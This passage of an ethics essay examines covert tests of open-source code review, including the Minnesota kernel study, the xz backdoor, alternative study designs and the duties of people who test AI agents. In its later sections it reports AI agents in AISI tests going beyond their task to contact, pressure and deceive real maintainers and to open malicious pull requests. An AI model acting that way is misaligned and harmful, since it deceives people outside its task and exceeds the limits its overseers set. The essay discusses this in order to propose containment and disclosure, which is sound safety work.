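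Users are in a weaker position than maintainers, because researchers cannot ask them all for consent and most have never heard of the projects they depend on. The argument that covert tests serve users assumes that the tests do not harm them. In the Minnesota study, users' safety depended on the researchers reaching each maintainer before the merge. *The Menlo Report* does not require researchers to eliminate every risk, because that would prevent useful work, but it does make them responsible for planning for unlikely disasters. A plan to email maintainers in time gives little protection to the billions of devices that could be affected.

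Covert tests also take up maintainers' unpaid time, which is scarcer now than in 2020. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), from OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, advises maintainers on handling AI-generated contributions and vulnerability reports "without being buried by them". Even five test patches, which a researcher may reasonably call a small burden, add to the patches a maintainer already receives from everyone else.

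The harm to trust can reach projects that were never studied. In the same mailing-list discussion, David A. Wheeler wrote that the researchers' failure to get consent left "no faith that these researchers limited their attacks", and recommended that other open-source projects search their code for the university's contributions. Ariadne Conill replied that Aditya Pakki's patches were likely to be part of the experiment because they had the same "feel". The university and LWN later concluded that Pakki's patches were not part of it. When researchers use false names and do not say which patches are theirs, their honest colleagues can come under suspicion.

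Engelhardt warned that an angry response might also teach future researchers to hide so well that maintainers could not tell them from a hostile foreign hacking group. That risk is a reason to give researchers an acceptable way to study code review, not to tolerate secret tests.

### How large a covert test would have to be

A small covert test does little harm but seldom gives a precise result. Suppose researchers want to estimate the share of flawed patches that a project's reviewers catch, to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. If the true share is about half, they need roughly 96 flawed patches. They should also send about as many sound patches for comparison. At one hour per patch, the reviewers would lose 192 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work.

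The risk to users also grows. If reviewers approved half of the 96 flawed patches, the researchers would have to stop 48 of them before they were merged. Even if the researchers were too late only 1% of the time, there would be about a 38% chance (1 − 0.99^48) that at least one flawed patch was merged.

A test meant to detect only gross failures of review can use far fewer patches. If reviewers catch two thirds of blatantly harmful patches, three such patches will all get past them less than 4% of the time, so three approvals would be good evidence that review was badly flawed. But the Minnesota patches were subtle, so three approvals would have been much weaker evidence.

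### Whether xz vindicates the kernel study

The xz attack gives limited support to the view that the kernel's developers punished people who were trying to warn them. Both cases show that someone with bad intentions can take advantage of a project's trust. Wu and Lu's suggestion that projects check contributors' identities also looks better in hindsight, because Jia Tan's attack depended on a false identity.

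But the study and the attack concerned different weaknesses. Wu and Lu asked whether a stranger could get a flawed patch past a reviewer. Jia Tan was already a maintainer and could release the backdoor without anyone's approval. Even if the kernel's reviewers had caught every flawed patch, that would not have shown whether xz was safe. The closest match in the xz attack was the small change that disabled a safety feature. Lasse Collin may have overlooked it, but it too came from a trusted colleague.

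The July 2026 attack was much more like the kernel study. An unknown account sent a harmful change that looked like a bug fix, and the maintainer refused it. The refusal is a single case, so it doesn't prove the study wrong, just as xz alone doesn't prove it right.

A later attack also can't justify a study with a poor method. The xz attack made good evidence about review more valuable, but three untypical patches are still poor evidence. Collin was short of time and help, not warnings about malicious contributors, and another covert test would have taken up more of his time.

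A covert test of the weakness that Jia Tan used would be far harder to justify than the kernel study. A researcher would have to befriend an exhausted volunteer under a false name, work alongside them for two years and accept the right to release their software, just to see whether they noticed. It is hard to imagine an ethics board approving this, so the Jia Tan attack gives little support to covert testing.

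### The comparison with phishing drills

Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, without telling them when the emails will come. Few people find this outrageous. A patch planted to test maintainers can look like the same exercise.

Phishing drills differ from covert tests of volunteer maintainers because an employer runs them. The employer pays for the time the drill takes, owns the computers involved and can ensure that a click leads only to a training page. Its staff have usually accepted its security policy as part of the job. A volunteer maintainer has no such agreement with a university, and a patch they approve may go out to the public. The comparison with phishing drills works for a company that tests its own paid maintainers on its own software, as long as the harmful code can't reach a release.

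For volunteers, the project's leaders may be the nearest equivalent to an employer. *The Menlo Report* accepts that a network provider can sometimes consent on behalf of its customers, if the risk is minimal and researchers have no practical way to ask each customer. But unlike volunteers, customers have a contract with their provider, and researchers can easily find a maintainer's email address. The report also says that one group member's consent does not count as consent from the others.

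Oakes agreed that the Minnesota team should have asked Linux for permission. Scott Desposato, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Times Higher Education that people don't like being treated as guinea pigs, and that researchers should seek permission whenever possible. Neither said whether a few leaders could give permission on everyone's behalf. The kernel's current rules do not allow this.

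### Other ways to test code review

| Design | Consent | Realism | Risk to users | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited reviewers read prepared code | All participants agree; researchers may hide the focus on security | Limited, because the code is unfamiliar and nothing is at stake | None | About one review each, from people who chose to take part |
| Maintainers review planted flaws in a private copy of their project | All participants agree | Better, because they know the code, but they also know about the study | None if the copy stays private | Several hours or days each, which researchers can pay for |
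| Researchers study past reviews | Not needed for public records | Real decisions, but mostly about honest mistakes | Very low if researchers report unfixed flaws privately | Almost none |
| Researchers simulate the project and its maintainers | No people take part | Useful for studying AI agents, poor for studying human reviewers | None if the simulation is isolated | None |
| Leaders approve a test but reviewers do not know | Leaders only | High | Low if leaders can block every planted patch | Unpaid time from people who did not agree |
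| Reviewers agree to tests at unknown times | All reviewers agree | Fairly high | Low if someone can block every planted patch | Time that reviewers have agreed to give |

Researchers can start most easily by studying past reviews. This can still do harm if it reveals an unrepaired flaw, so USENIX expects researchers to report vulnerabilities to the people responsible as soon as they find them. The design's main weakness is that the records contain few known attacks.

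Researchers can safely plant flaws in a private copy of a project. Suppose they pay 20 of its maintainers to review ten patches each, two of which contain planted flaws. The 40 reviews of flawed patches would be enough to estimate a detection rate near 50% to within about 15 percentage points, though the margin would be somewhat wider because reviews by the same person are not independent. At one hour per patch and $100 an hour, paying the maintainers would cost $20,000. The maintainers would know they were in a study, but unlike the participants in Braz and colleagues' experiments, they would be reading familiar code.

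Recruiting people also takes up their time. The kernel's documentation discourages surveys because developers already get too much email and gain nothing from answering. It suggests that researchers go to developers' events to explain what a study would offer participants. This is slower than a mass email and favours people who can travel.

Researchers could repeat AISI's experiments with a consenting human in place of the language model that played the maintainer. The agent would try to persuade this person in a simulation with no connection to the outside world. The results would show whether pressure and false second opinions work on people.

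Approval by a project's leaders makes a covert test safer, because someone inside can block the planted patches and stop the test. But the reviewers still haven't consented, and the approach only works if the leaders are not also the reviewers. Many widely used packages have only one maintainer, so asking for permission would reveal the test. At xz, asking both maintainers would have informed Jia Tan, the one who planted the backdoor.

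In a better design, researchers would ask all the reviewers to agree that they may be tested at some point in the next year. Reviewers might be more careful for the first few weeks, but few people can stay alert for a year, and a maintainer who reads 500 patches will seldom be thinking about the three that are tests. The maintainers who agree may be more confident than those who refuse, so the results could be too favourable. The kernel's rules also require full disclosure to the developers involved, and it is unclear whether telling reviewers everything except the dates and the patches would be enough.

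Together, these designs can measure most of what a project needs to know to improve its review, although they do not reproduce every feature of a real attack and none shows exactly what an unsuspecting maintainer does on an ordinary day. It is therefore difficult to show that a fully covert test is necessary.

### The duties of people who test AI agents

When AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, it was studying a model rather than maintainers. The people the agent contacted would therefore probably not count as human subjects under the American definition, even if that definition applied in Britain. An ethics board that considered only human subjects would probably have left them out. *The Menlo Report* uses a broader test, whether the work could harm anyone, which would have covered them.

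The arguments for covert tests do not justify AISI's test either, because they apply only when a study would fail if reviewers knew about it. AISI's test would have worked just as well, or better, if its agent had never contacted a maintainer, so the contact had no scientific benefit to weigh against the harm.

Research on live malicious software, which *The Menlo Report* discusses, is a closer comparison. A researcher may need to run such a program and let it communicate with the criminals who control it, and it could infect other people's computers despite several layers of protection. Under *The Menlo Report*'s guidance, researchers may weigh this risk against the benefit of understanding the program, but they should also limit any damage and prepare for accidents. Researchers should take at least the same care with an agent told to carry out a cyberattack with its misuse filters off.

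Containment comes first because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. If a test needs the open internet, someone who can stop the agent immediately should be watching it. These precautions make some tests less realistic and more expensive, but maintainers should not have to bear the burden of making tests realistic.

Testers should also state the limits of the task clearly, including a ban on contacting or deceiving anyone outside it. In AISI's simulations, adding one sentence about scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks, but the remaining 8% failure rate is far too high for a test that could affect real people. Someone also needs to be available who can refuse the agent's requests for approval.

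If an agent reaches outsiders, the testers need to tell them quickly. A maintainer with an open malicious pull request needs a warning within minutes or hours, before anyone merges it, while a full public account can wait until the testers understand what happened. *The Menlo Report* recommends preparing a list of contacts in advance. Where testers can't reach everyone affected, it suggests telling a service provider that can act on their behalf, such as GitHub or a package registry.

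Testers also have a duty to repair the damage. They should remove what the agent left behind and give the project a complete list of the agent's accounts and contributions. The kernel's developers had to demand such a list from the Minnesota researchers. People will still have lost the time they spent on the agent's pull requests, so a testing organisation could offer to pay for that time or lend the project an engineer to check the rest of its code.

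In its guidelines, USENIX asks researchers to take responsibility for harm they did not foresee, document it and try to put it right. It explicitly calls it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write about how others could avoid it. A laboratory that now gives an agent the same freedom can't say, as AISI could in July 2026, that it has never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

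Developers who still want to know how an agent performs on real projects can find out openly. The kernel's documentation asks researchers who send patches to explain how they found the problem, how they tested the fix and who else reviewed it. A company could label its agent's patches, have its own engineers check them first and send only a few, to projects that accept AI contributions. The maintainers of those projects have already agreed to consider honest patches like these, and their replies would show whether the agent's work was useful.

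### Two views and their hardest cases

One view, which the kernel's documentation takes, is that nobody may experiment on maintainers without the agreement of each person involved. The rule is easy to apply, and it doesn't rely on researchers to judge the risks of their own work. It also prevents harm that no single study would cause. If 50 research groups each sent five flawed patches to the same project, its reviewers would receive 250, even though each study would be small.

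This view is hardest to defend when a covert test would probably protect a great many people and burden the reviewers very little. Suppose the leaders of a widely used login program suspect that its reviewers approve each other's changes without reading them. They send three obviously harmful patches under a false name, make sure nobody can merge them, and explain everything the next day. If the reviewers approve all three, the leaders have found a serious danger to users and taken only a few minutes of the reviewers' time. Asking for consent first would have put the reviewers on their guard.

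Someone who holds the strict view could call this management rather than research. The Common Rule supports the distinction, because it defines research as work meant to produce generalisable knowledge, and these leaders only want to fix their own project. But the reviewers would be deceived either way, and if that is wrong because they did not agree to it, it is still wrong when it is called management.

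One view is that a covert test can be acceptable under strict conditions. *The Menlo Report* and the USENIX guidelines leave room for this, although neither endorses secret tests of maintainers. Reasonable conditions would be that no open method can answer the question, that independent reviewers approve the plan beforehand, and that somebody in the project can block every planted patch. The test would also have to be large enough to answer its question, and the researchers would have to debrief everyone promptly.

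The kernel study is the hardest case for this view, because the researchers took precautions and believed they had acted responsibly. People who want to run an experiment are likely to underestimate its risks. Conditions loose enough for researchers to apply by themselves will not stop the next study of this kind.

Under conditions as strict as those above, the two views lead to the same conclusion in most real cases. Both rule out the kernel study, because nobody in the project could block the patches and no independent body had reviewed the plan. Both also rule out covert tests of a project with a single maintainer, since nobody else in the project could approve them. They still differ over whether leaders of larger projects may covertly test their own reviewers, which depends on whether volunteers give those leaders any authority to deceive them for the sake of the project's users. A project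 could resolve this for itself by stating in its rules that unannounced tests may happen and asking each reviewer to accept this before they start.
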